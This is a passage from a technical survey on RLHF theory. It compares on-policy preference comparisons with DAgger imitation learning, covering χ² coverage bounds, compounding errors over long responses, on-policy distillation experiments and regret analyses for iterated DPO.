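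$$V_{r^*}(\pi^*) - V_{r^*}(\pi_i) \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_i)\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_i}(\Delta)}, \qquad \chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_i) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_i}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_i(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

The χ² divergence is zero when the policies are identical. It is very large when π* often gives responses that π_i almost never gives.

On-policy labels control the variance. For two independent draws from π_i, the average of (Δ(y₁) − Δ(y₂))² is twice the variance of Δ, and Δ(y₁) − Δ(y₂) is the reward model's error in the score difference that determines the label. If all scores lie between −C and C, the slope of σ is at least 1/(3 + e^{2C}) over the possible differences, as Cen and colleagues show. A large error in the score difference therefore produces a noticeable error in the predicted probability. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality, which relates errors in probability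 to excess log loss, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_i}(\Delta) \;\le\; \frac{(3+e^{2C})^2}{4}\; e_i$$

The factor is about 27 for C = 1 and 41,000 for C = 3. It is large because raters almost always agree about very unequal responses, so their labels barely distinguish a score gap of 5 from one of 6. But the factor is fixed, and the average variance tends to zero as the regret does. The regret bound does not limit χ²(π*‖π_i).

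### Three responses

In one bad case, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 0.1. The reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C at −3 instead of 2.

| Response | True reward | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Reward model's score | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| B | 1 | 0.499 | 0.022 | 1 | 0.99995 |
| C | 2 | 0.001 | 0.978 | −3 | 9 × 10⁻²¹ |

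Such a score can arise without any mistake by the developers. Only differences between scores matter, so A's score can be fixed at 0, with the others limited to between −3 and 3. If the first 1,000 pairs come from the reference policy, about two of them, on average, will compare C with another response. Raters following the Bradley–Terry model prefer B to C 27% of the time. If C loses all its comparisons, the best fit to the data gives it a score of −3, the lowest allowed. C also has a 14% chance of never appearing in those pairs, and then the labels don't determine its score.

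Once C has a score of −3, only about one pair in 6 × 10¹⁹ will contain it. At a million pairs per round, the first such pair would take about 60 trillion rounds to appear on average. Almost every pair compares B with itself, and every reward model has the same loss on such a pair, 0.693. The wrong score for C adds only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to the average loss. A reward model with the correct score would fit the pooled comparisons slightly worse, because C lost the few it was in. The average regret therefore stays near zero after the early rounds, and the hindsight loss is about as low as the random labels allow.

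The learned policy has a regularised value of only 0.93, compared with 1.31 for the optimal policy. According to Bagnell, DAgger training either finds a good policy or the pooled data become too hard to fit. With comparisons, there is a third possibility, since the reward model can fit the data very well while the policy is still poor.

In the χ² bound, the variance is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the divergence is 1.1 × 10²⁰. The square root of their product is 4.9, far above the true gap of 0.38. Most of the slack comes from dropping the middle term of the decomposition, −β KL(π*‖π_i), which is −4.5 here. Although loose in this case, the bound is useful for identifying what can go wrong.

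The damage depends on β. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives C only 0.4% of the time, so the wrong score causes a loss of less than 0.004. The learned policy still produces C in about one pair in 19,000, which gives raters a chance to correct the score. The problem is severe when developers want the policy to move far from the reference policy, towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

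Xie and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can occur with only two responses. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy that rarely gives the better response. With at least some fixed probability, every policy that Online DPO produces falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8 for as many as ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At one comparison per round, that is about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01 and 36 billion when β = 0.005. The method samples on-policy and keeps all its data, but it may never sample the better response during those rounds. The same conclusion holds for offline DPO and for a version of Online DPO that collects a large batch from each policy.

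This failure can be easy to miss because "regret" has two meanings. In papers on RLHF, including the monograph by Chen and colleagues, it often means the accumulated gap in value between π* and the policies used. In DAgger's analysis, it means excess loss in predicting labels. The three-response example has almost no regret in DAgger's sense, but its accumulated value gap grows by 0.38 every round.

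### What an expert would have revealed

DAgger's expert would have solved the problem with one label. The expert would give C as the right response to the prompt, no matter how rarely the learner produced it, and the next fit would raise C's probability.

DAgger's cost bound needs no χ² term for the same reason. The bound adds up how much more the learner's action costs than the expert's in each state the learner visits. The label supplies the expert's action, so a learner with low loss must usually choose it. But a reward model can have low loss on comparisons between B and B, or between A and B, even if none of them includes the best response, which the average of Δ under π* depends on.

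The size of the χ² term depends on coverage, which is how well the sampled responses represent those that the target policy would give. A policy can have poor coverage even if it produces many different responses. Here, the target is π* and the sampler is π_i, and both have the exponential form of the regularised optimum, so their ratio is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_i(y)} = \frac{\exp(\Delta(y)/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_i}\big[\exp(\Delta(y')/\beta)\big]}$$

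If the reward model overrates a response, Δ is negative and the policy gives it too often, so raters get more chances to judge it. If the reward model underrates a response, the policy gives it exponentially less often, so new labels rarely correct the error. Small errors do little harm, because χ² is at most exp(2D/β) − 1 when no score is off by more than D. With β = 0.1, this bound is 1.7 for D = 0.05 but about 22,000 for D = 0.5. Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, coverage improves as the reward model gets better.

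The example is deliberately pessimistic in treating the three scores as unrelated, so that comparing A with B gives no information about C. Suppose instead that the reward is proportional to the number of correct facts in a response, and that A has none, B has one and C has two. From comparisons of A and B, we can then work out the value of a correct fact, and therefore the score of C.

Kim and colleagues define coverage in a way that allows for this. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and compare how much the features vary under each policy. Their coverage number is the smallest factor by which one must multiply the sampler's variation to match or exceed the target's in every direction, so lower is better. With the number of facts as the only feature, the coverage number for the pair of reference and optimal policies is 0.09, although the largest ratio of their probabilities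 is 978. A neural reward model also shares features across responses, which helps it score responses it has never seen, but it is hard to know in advance how well it will score the rare good ones.

### Learning a model for planning

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) is a closer precedent for iterated RLHF than DAgger for imitation. It adapts DAgger to a problem in which the learner produces a model and a separate procedure turns that model into a policy. The developers know the cost of each state and action but not how the system moves from one state to the next. They fit a model of the system's behaviour, use planning to compute a good policy for that model, and run the policy on the real system to collect more data. In RLHF, the unknown part is the reward, and training the policy against the reward model corresponds to the planning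 step.

The approach has a familiar weakness. Where data are scarce, the model may predict costs that are much too low, and planning then favours exactly those regions. This is over-optimisation in a different setting. Ross and Bagnell first analyse a method that collects one batch of data from an exploration distribution ν and fits the model once. For any competing policy π′, they prove that

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{oc}} + \frac{c_\nu^{\hat\pi} + c_\nu^{\pi'}}{2}\, H\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{prd}}$$

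Here J is expected cost, ε_oc is the error from imperfect planning, ε_prd is the model's prediction error on ν, and H is a constant that depends on the time horizon and the range of costs. The number c_ν^π is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits the pair to how often ν does. This ratio can be very large for the learned policy π̂, because nobody knows in advance which states and actions planning will lead it to visit.

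Their iterative method draws half of each round's data from the current policy and half from ν, adds them to the pool and refits. The bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \bar\varepsilon_{\mathrm{oc}} + c_\nu^{\pi'} H\,\big(\bar\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mdl}} + \bar\varepsilon_{\mathrm{rgt}}\big)$$

where ε̄_mdl is the error of the best model in the class on the pooled data, ε̄_rgt is the average regret, and ε̄_oc is the average planning error. The ratio for the learned policy has gone, because half the data now come from the learned policies themselves. The ratio for the competing policy remains. Ross and Bagnell call this factor "inevitable", since no method can expect to match a policy that spends its time where the data rarely reach. On-policy data remove one form of mismatch, and the exploration distribution must deal with the other.

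The tests used a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The tasks were to hover despite noise, with or without a delay in the controls, and to circle a point with the nose facing inwards. The exploration data came from one of three sources: small random perturbations of the desired path, an expert controller, or the expert with noise added to its controls. The iterative method worked well with all three sources on every task, while the single-batch method did well with only one source in each hovering test.

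The comparison with an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng is more relevant to RLHF. That method also runs the current policy and pools all the data, but it uses expert demonstrations only in the first round. Its policies improved and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of exploration data after that round. Iterated RLHF is similar when its first comparisons come from the reference policy and all later ones come from the policy in training. Pooling keeps the early comparisons, but their share of the data shrinks each round. If no model in the class fits all the data, refitting can make the model less accurate on the early comparisons in order to fit the newer ones better. Splitting each round's comparisons evenly between the reference policy and the policy in training prevents this.

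The same remedy works for comparisons. Draw each response from π_i or from a fixed source ν with equal probability, and call the mixture ρ_i. Repeating the Cauchy–Schwarz argument with ρ_i gives

$$V_{r^*}(\pi^*) - V_{r^*}(\pi_i) \;\le\; \sqrt{\big(2\chi^2(\pi^*\|\nu) + 4\big)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho_i}(\Delta)}$$

The coverage term no longer depends on π_i, so a bad reward model cannot make it worse. In the three-response example, even the reference policy would work as ν. About one pair in 1,000 would then contain C, so 100,000 new comparisons would include about 100 that could correct C's score.

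This works because the reference policy gives C once in a thousand responses. If the best response is a long proof that the reference policy would essentially never write, ν has to come from elsewhere. For control problems, Ross and Bagnell suggest using expert demonstrations or knowledge of the task. In preference training, answers written by people or stronger models could serve the same purpose. Responses from other models, such as the 23 used for OLMo 3's DPO data, can therefore be useful even if they differ from the policy's own.

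### Convexity

The argument so far assumes a no-regret learner. Refitting on all the data provides one only if the losses are strongly convex, and the logistic loss used for comparisons is not strongly convex in general. Its curvature at score difference z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.018 at z = 4 and 0.00005 at z = 10. The curvature approaches zero as z grows, so no positive constant μ bounds it from below for all z.

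Limiting the scores helps only for comparisons that the data contain. For a reward that is linear in its features, Cen and colleagues show that the curvature of the loss is proportional, up to constants, to how much the features differ within the sampled pairs. If no pair differs in some feature, the loss is flat with respect to that feature's weight. In the three-response example, pairs of B with B provide no curvature, and the loss in later rounds barely depends on C's score. As a policy concentrates on one response, its comparisons satisfy the assumption behind refitting less and less.

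For linear rewards, this gap is easy to close because the logistic loss is still convex. Ross and Bagnell note that no-regret algorithms exist for convex losses, including gradient descent and a version of Follow-the-Leader with an added penalty on large weights. However, average regret falls more slowly than it would with strong convexity, generally in proportion to 1/√N rather than almost in proportion to 1/N. At the slower rate, reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds.

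Neural networks make the loss non-convex, as they do in DAgger, so refitting may stop at a solution that is not the best fit to the pooled comparisons. The bound on prediction loss is therefore unproven for the reward models that developers use, and applies to them only by analogy. Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that guarantees for general function classes remain far from covering deep networks. Better optimisation theory would not solve the coverage problem, because the reward model in the three-response example already fits its data almost perfectly.

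## Compounding errors in long responses and agent tasks

Since one response does not affect the next prompt, we can view each response as a single choice. T is then 1, and the T² bound puts behaviour cloning at no disadvantage. But a language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

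For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and T can be in the thousands. A wrong line early in a proof changes every later state, much as a small steering error moves the car. In agent tasks the model also calls tools, and the results of its commands become part of the next state.

Both views describe the same distribution over responses, but they lead to different expectations about whether training on text the model did not generate works less well as responses get longer.

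### Cloning with log loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behavior cloning need not get worse as sequences get longer. Their main result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the policy class contains the expert's rule, and that training minimises the log loss, which is the sum of −log of the probability that the policy gives to each of the expert's actions. Next-token prediction already trains language models on this loss.

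The probability of a whole run is the product of its step probabilities, so minimising the log loss makes the complete recorded runs as likely as possible. In Kääriäinen's example, with an error rate of 0.01 over 100 predictions, the learner gives a complete correct sequence a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, whereas the expert's rule gives it 1. Over ten recorded sequences, the learner's likelihood is about 1/23,000 of the expert's. If the class contains the expert's rule, minimising the log loss will therefore not select this learner.

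The general result uses the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of complete runs τ under two policies:

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no runs in common. A deterministic learner that departs from the expert in 1% of runs has a squared distance of 0.02. Let the total cost of a run lie between 0 and R, and let n be the number of recorded runs. In terms of cost, the result is

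$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; 4R\, D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)}{n}$$

where the second inequality holds with probability 1 − δ. T appears nowhere. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the extra cost is at most 0.014R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert choose different actions at some point in a run. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, and recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. After the first disagreement, the learner can lose at most R.

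The T² bound still holds, but the older analysis was wrong to combine it with a separate worst case for ε. It showed that n runs reduce the error rate to about log|Π|/n, then multiplied that rate by RT. Errors can remain that frequent only if they are concentrated in a few runs, in which case the chance of departing is close to ε rather than Tε. If the errors are spread out, one to a run, complete runs reveal them about T times as fast.

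| Method | Extra cost, up to constants | One score per run (R = 1) | A cost at every step (R = T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older analysis | $RT\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $T\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $T^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |
| Cloning with log loss | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $T\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |
| DAgger | $uT\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $uT\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $uT\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |

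A cleverer interactive method cannot do better in general either. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times T/n. The bound holds even though the expert can repair any mistake with a loss of 1.

DAgger can still outperform cloning in some cases. It can do so when the policy class has a separate policy for every step, so that its size grows with T, but language models use the same weights at every position. It can also do so when the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule but its later corrections are simple. Cloning must learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction from a handful of runs. Noisy demonstrations are a third case. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*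 (2026) reports a proof by Sriraman and colleagues that, when a known random process corrupts the expert's actions, offline imitation can need exponentially many samples in T, while interactive imitation needs only polynomially many.

A language model used as the expert samples its tokens at random, so the assumption of a deterministic expert does not hold. Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this case, of order R√(log|Π|/n), which also does not depend on T when R is fixed. When losses add up over the steps, the number of runs needed can grow as T², but the same is true of interactive methods in the worst case.

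In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, which makes the policy class realizable. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with task length in a walking simulation, and it shrank slightly in an Atari game. It did grow when a language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the expert network, which had to be more complex for longer sequences, as measured by the size of its weights. Weight size is only a proxy for complexity, so the bracket results do not rule out compounding errors.

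### When the class cannot match the expert

A small model that copies a large one may be unable to reproduce its behaviour however much data it sees, and in that case length matters again. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's states, cloning that minimises only the number of disagreements can lose as much as RTε, or T²ε when losses can occur at every step.

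Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked whether the log loss avoids this. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2\big(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big) + \text{(a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows)}$$

The factor C measures how much worse the trained model is than the best model in the class. For next-token prediction with the log loss, C can grow in proportion to T, even with unlimited data. Suppose the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert and T is 1,000. Ignoring constants, training can then return a model with a squared distance of 0.1. For quality scores between 0 and 1, the upper bound on lost quality rises from 0.01 to about 0.32.

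The data contain enough information to avoid this amplification. An estimator that compares candidate models on whole sequences keeps C constant whatever the length, but the optimisation it requires is impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every power of T, even for simple linear models. Learning the text in chunks of K tokens lowers C to about T/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

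It is less clear whether an interactive expert would help. The linear growth extends to some interactive methods, including Ross and Bagnell's scheme of training one policy per step. However, in the example behind that result, the best possible error is 2⁻ᵀ, which is negligible for any long response. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods avoid this growth. DAgger's bound for this situation, uTε_N, is smaller than T²ε if the expert recovers quickly and the class fits the learner's states about as well as the expert's. So the horizon argument for DAgger holds mainly when a weaker model imitates a stronger one on a task with recoverable mistakes.

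### Teachers that label the learner's own steps

On-policy distillation trains a small student model with labels from a stronger teacher model. The student writes a response, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's text. Leaving aside an agent's separate turns, the standard loss in *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) is

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

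where y_{<t} is the student's text before position t. As in DAgger, the learner determines the states and the expert supplies the labels. Unlike DAgger, the method does not pool old data, so the regret bound for Follow-the-Leader does not apply to it.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm. Its agents fixed reported bugs in real software projects by searching files, editing code and submitting a patch. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. As in DAgger, the teacher labelled every turn and sometimes took control, though less often in later rounds. Unlike in DAgger, the student trained only on each round's new data, without the data from earlier rounds.

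The team trained on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym and tested mainly on SWE-bench Verified, where 466 of the 500 tasks would run. They compared their method with cloning on the teacher's successful runs, with on-policy distillation, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards patches for passing the project's tests.

| Training | Tasks solved, 4B student | Tasks solved, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
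| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

GRPO is not quite comparable because it trained on only 293 tasks. DAgger-style mixing beats cloning by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger. With 466 tasks, the standard error of each difference is nearly 3 points if we treat the two results as independent, so only the larger lead is clearly more than noise. On 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, the smaller student solved 17 after DAgger-style training and 15 after cloning.

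Measuring the mismatch directly is more informative. Li and colleagues let the 4B student work on 100 tasks and computed its KL divergence from the teacher in the states it reached. Under cloning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger-style training, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. More expert recordings eventually made the cloned student less like the teacher on its own runs, as we would expect from DAgger's theory.

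On-policy distillation draws all its states from the student, yet it did worse than the DAgger-style mixture. After 3,000 training samples, the distilled 4B student solved 13 of 100 benchmark tasks, while the DAgger-style student solved 20. Li and colleagues attribute this to the student being weak early in training, when its runs soon stop making progress. DAgger lets the expert act in early rounds for the same reason. But the methods also used different losses, and the experiment did not vary task length. The result supports training on the learner's own states, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from reducing compounding errors.

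### Where teacher labels lose value

DAgger assumes that the expert knows what to do in any state the learner reaches. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this by having a teacher finish solutions that a student had begun. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell quickly towards the student's. In DAgger's terms, these mistakes have a large u because even the expert cannot undo them.

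The same study trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on labels from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Labels on the first 30% of each response worked about as well as labels on all of it, while the student learned almost nothing from labels on the last 30%. This may be partly because the end of a solution often just writes out a conclusion. But the student's divergence from the teacher also fell by only about 20% before progress stopped, so the student was far from matching the teacher on text the student had written. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes similar stalls across several models and tasks.

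Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the problem reversed exposure bias. In on-policy distillation the teacher has to label states that are unfamiliar to it, whereas with cloning the student meets unfamiliar states when it is used. They found that the teacher's predictions on student text diverged further from its predictions on its own text as the text grew longer. Their method returns to the last point where the student's reasoning was sound and has the teacher continue from there, which improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the problem can reinforce itself. The student does not improve at positions where the labels are useless, its uncorrected text takes the teacher further into unfamiliar states, and the useful part of the response may shrink as training continues.

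Labels do not always have to come from a teacher that can solve the problem. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared training problems that the teacher could solve with ones it could not. For a given teacher, the two sets worked about equally well, with slightly larger gains from the unsolved set. A teacher's next-token probabilities can evidently be useful locally even when its final answer is wrong.

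### The objection to labelling every step

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, argue that DAgger does not suit language-model agents. It requires the teacher to correct every step as it happens, but many steps can be judged only later, when a tool returns a result or the task fails. For example, a search query may look sensible but return nothing useful. DAgger also treats every label as correct, although teacher models make mistakes.

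SCoRe has the student attempt the whole task first. The teacher then reads the run, finds the earliest error and replaces that one step, and the student carries on from there. If the student fails again, the teacher makes another correction, up to a limit of five. Only runs that end in success become training data, which filters out most bad corrections. A second stage applies reinforcement learning, starting just before the student's original error.

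Lyu and colleagues prove that the student's cost exceeds the teacher's by at most Tε, where ε is the error rate in the student's own states. This is DAgger's bound with u = 1. Their analysis assigns each step a cost of 1 if it is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the bound limits the number of mistakes, not the number of failed tasks, and a single early mistake can still ruin a run. They describe the result as conditional on these assumptions.

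After cloning a 72-billion-parameter teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.0 on eight mathematical and factual benchmarks. Training on corrected runs raised this to 46.1, and reinforcement learning raised it to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1. Two thirds of the improvement therefore came from reinforcement learning, the stage that relies least on imitation. The main comparisons do not include DAgger, so they don't show that correcting the first error works better than labeling every step.

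Li and colleagues found that teacher labels at every turn helped on long software tasks, which is evidence against the claim that DAgger cannot work for such agents. The point about delayed consequences is stronger, and it also applies to robots and cars. AggreVaTe accounts for these consequences, but it needs an expert that can finish the task from wherever the learner has left it.

### One label per response

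Preference training on single responses provides none of these step-by-step corrections. For a 500-token response, a teacher gives 500 sets of next-token probabilities. A rater who compares two such responses gives at most one bit, which doesn't identify the wrong token or a better one. If the policy makes an early mistake and builds on it, the rater reads text that already contains the consequences and gives one label that covers them all.

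DAgger's improvement from T² to T cannot explain the benefit of on-policy comparisons in this setting, because the loss has one term per comparison, however long the responses are, and the range of the scores does not grow with T. Even for imitation, the improvement largely disappears under realizability when each run gets a single score. Foster and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that offline preference training works as well as on-policy training, because it covers learning from an expert's actions and DPO learns from comparisons.

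Length can still matter because it affects how well the data cover the target policy's responses. Suppose another model wrote the responses, and its distribution over each token differs slightly from the target policy's, with a χ² divergence of 0.01. If the tokens are independent, the divergence for a response of T tokens is 1.01ᵀ − 1, which is about 1.7 for 100 tokens and 21,000 for 1,000. Long responses from another model can therefore represent the target policy very poorly, even if the two models' distributions over each token are nearly the same.

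DAgger's argument about horizon would apply more directly if raters compared possible next steps in states that the policy had reached. SCoRe produces such comparisons, since each correction gives two versions of a step after the same history, with the teacher's version preferred. Conversations could supply them too, because a model's reply affects what the user writes next, but rating the whole conversation once treats it as one long response.

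## Coverage and regret bounds for on-policy comparisons

Poor coverage harms preference training, and on-policy sampling might fix it, even though DAgger's argument about long tasks does not apply to comparisons of single responses. Several groups have proved theorems about this coverage problem using comparisons instead of expert actions. They disagree about whether the benefit comes from on-policy collection.

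### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares offline DPO with standard RLHF when both start from the same labelled pairs, sampled from the reference policy. It measures coverage by the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Under global coverage, this ratio is at most C_glo for any policy π. Since π could put all its probability on any single response, the reference policy must give every possible response with probability at least 1/C_glo. Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

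DPO needs global coverage because its loss ignores responses outside the data. Suppose A and B are equally good responses, and the reference policy gives each half the time and never gives a third response, C. The best regularised policy is then the reference policy. But DPO's loss depends only on how far the policy raises A relative to B, so a policy that gives A and B 5% each and C 90% has the same loss. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even under a stricter condition, where the policy's implied rewards must be nearly right for A and B individually. Giving each 45.2% makes both implied rewards too low by only 0.1β, yet it leaves 9.5% for C. Because the reference policy never gives C, the KL divergence is then infinite and the regularised value is minus infinity. Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, at about 1.7 if the reference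 policy gave C once in a billion responses.

Standard RLHF avoids this leak because it uses a separate reward model whose scores stay between −B and B. The resulting policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by bounded factors, so C stays at zero and the KL divergence is at most 2B/β. Local coverage within that distance is therefore enough. If the rewards have a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses, the lost value is of order C_loc√ε, compared with C_glo√ε for DPO.

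Global coverage is infeasible for long text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²³⁴⁹ possible responses of 500 tokens, and C_glo is at least as large as that count. Local coverage can also be hard to achieve. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted KL divergence is 20. A policy within that distance could give the same response half the time, even if the reference policy gives it only about once in 10¹⁸ samples.

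The theorem supports on-policy sampling over offline DPO, but it does not support collecting new preference labels, because the RLHF it covers uses a fixed reward model fitted to the offline comparisons.

Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, a method that uses on-policy responses only for the KL penalty. HyPO runs DPO on the stored pairs and estimates the penalty from the current policy's responses, which need no labels from people or a reward model. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO with both a 1.4-billion-parameter model (46.4% against 42.2%) and a 2.8-billion-parameter model (50.5% against 44.4%). Its KL divergence was also lower, at 27 against 45 for the smaller model and 49 against 69 for the larger. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, offline DPO lowered the score of Llama 3 8B from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. These results suggest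 that on-policy responses can help even without new judgements. HyPO still did worse than PPO, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that their theory may be incomplete. A later section describes an experiment that provides evidence against data coverage as the explanation.

The ratio of probabilities also does not account for features that responses share. Song and colleagues prove that when responses share features, DPO can raise the probability of the best response even if it never appears in the data, while lowering the probability of every response that does.

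### How coverage improves between rounds

Kim and colleagues measure coverage through features, and theirs is the most direct result on on-policy comparisons with fresh labels. Earlier theories mostly treated coverage as a fixed property of the starting model, whereas Kim and colleagues follow it from round to round. Their policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)$$

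where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of features and θ is the list of weights to learn. The target policy π* has weights θ*, which are the true reward's weights divided by β. The reference policy has all its weights at zero, and θ* lies at most a distance R away.

Let C(r) be the worst (largest) feature-based coverage number among policies whose weights are within distance r of θ*. Then C(0) = 1 and C(r) ≤ e^{2r}, so policies near the target are good sources of comparisons.

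The algorithm is iterated DPO, with each round using only its own n labelled pairs. If the current weights lie within r_k of θ*, then with high probability the new ones lie within r_{k+1}, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

The number A depends on β, R, the features and the logarithm of n. When the current policy has good coverage, the labels confine the new weights to a smaller region around θ*. Every policy in that region has better coverage, so the next batch of labels is more informative.

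For example, suppose R = 5, β = 0.2 and C(r) = 10,000^{r/5}, with A = 1/β² = 25, ignoring its other factors. With 40,000 labels per round, the sequence is as follows.

| Round | Distance from the target before | Coverage number | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.03 |

The three rounds use 120,000 labels. If all 120,000 pairs had come from the reference policy, the same formula would guarantee a distance of only 1.44.

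Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from the reference policy's responses. Their hard case has a target policy that gives all responses about equally often and a reference policy that strongly favours a few. Most offline pairs then reveal nothing about the rest. Roughly speaking, n offline comparisons are worth n/C comparisons from a well-placed sampler, where C is short for C(R). To bring the weights within ε of the target, the number of labels needed is of order

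$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ offline,} \qquad \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}\ \text{ on-policy}$$

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 1,000,000 offline comparisons and 39,000 on-policy ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

This is a separation between on-policy and offline collection, but A contains the factor 52e^{4βR}, which is about 2,800 when βR = 1. The theorem therefore proves an advantage only when C is very large, and the figures above illustrate how the totals scale. The saving is also limited, because as ε shrinks, both totals grow as 1/ε² and their ratio approaches C/R², which is 400 here.

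Both approaches need about C labels before they learn much, which is why the theorem requires large batches. This requirement also reconciles the theorem with the failure that Xie and colleagues proved for Online DPO. In their example, the reference policy rarely gives the better response, so C is exponentially large in 1/β. A first batch of more than C pairs would contain that response, but collecting that many is impractical when β is small. Under the extra assumption that C(r) grows fast enough, Kim and colleagues show that batches can shrink as coverage improves, with one larger batch at the end for precision. The total number of labels is then of order C + R²/ε², or about 12,500 in the example. They suggest that developers collect more of their labels early and late in training.

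Unlike DAgger, this algorithm discards old data, so the final policy depends only on the last batch of labels. Earlier rounds matter only because they move the sampler close to the target.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. Raters must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and their labels must have exactly the true probabilities. If an AI judge supplies the labels, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead. The policy class must have the softmax form above, with fixed features, and must contain the target policy. If it does not contain the target, an additional error term remains. The target policy's responses must also vary in every feature direction. Language models learn their own features during training, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

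Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed scorer. In reward distillation, the policy learns to reproduce the differences between a reward model's scores for pairs of the policy's own responses. Unlike individual preference labels, the scores have no random noise, so the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n until it reaches the reward model's own error. Coverage can therefore improve between rounds without fresh labels, though fresh labels remove the limit set by the reward model's error.

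### Choosing the responses in advance

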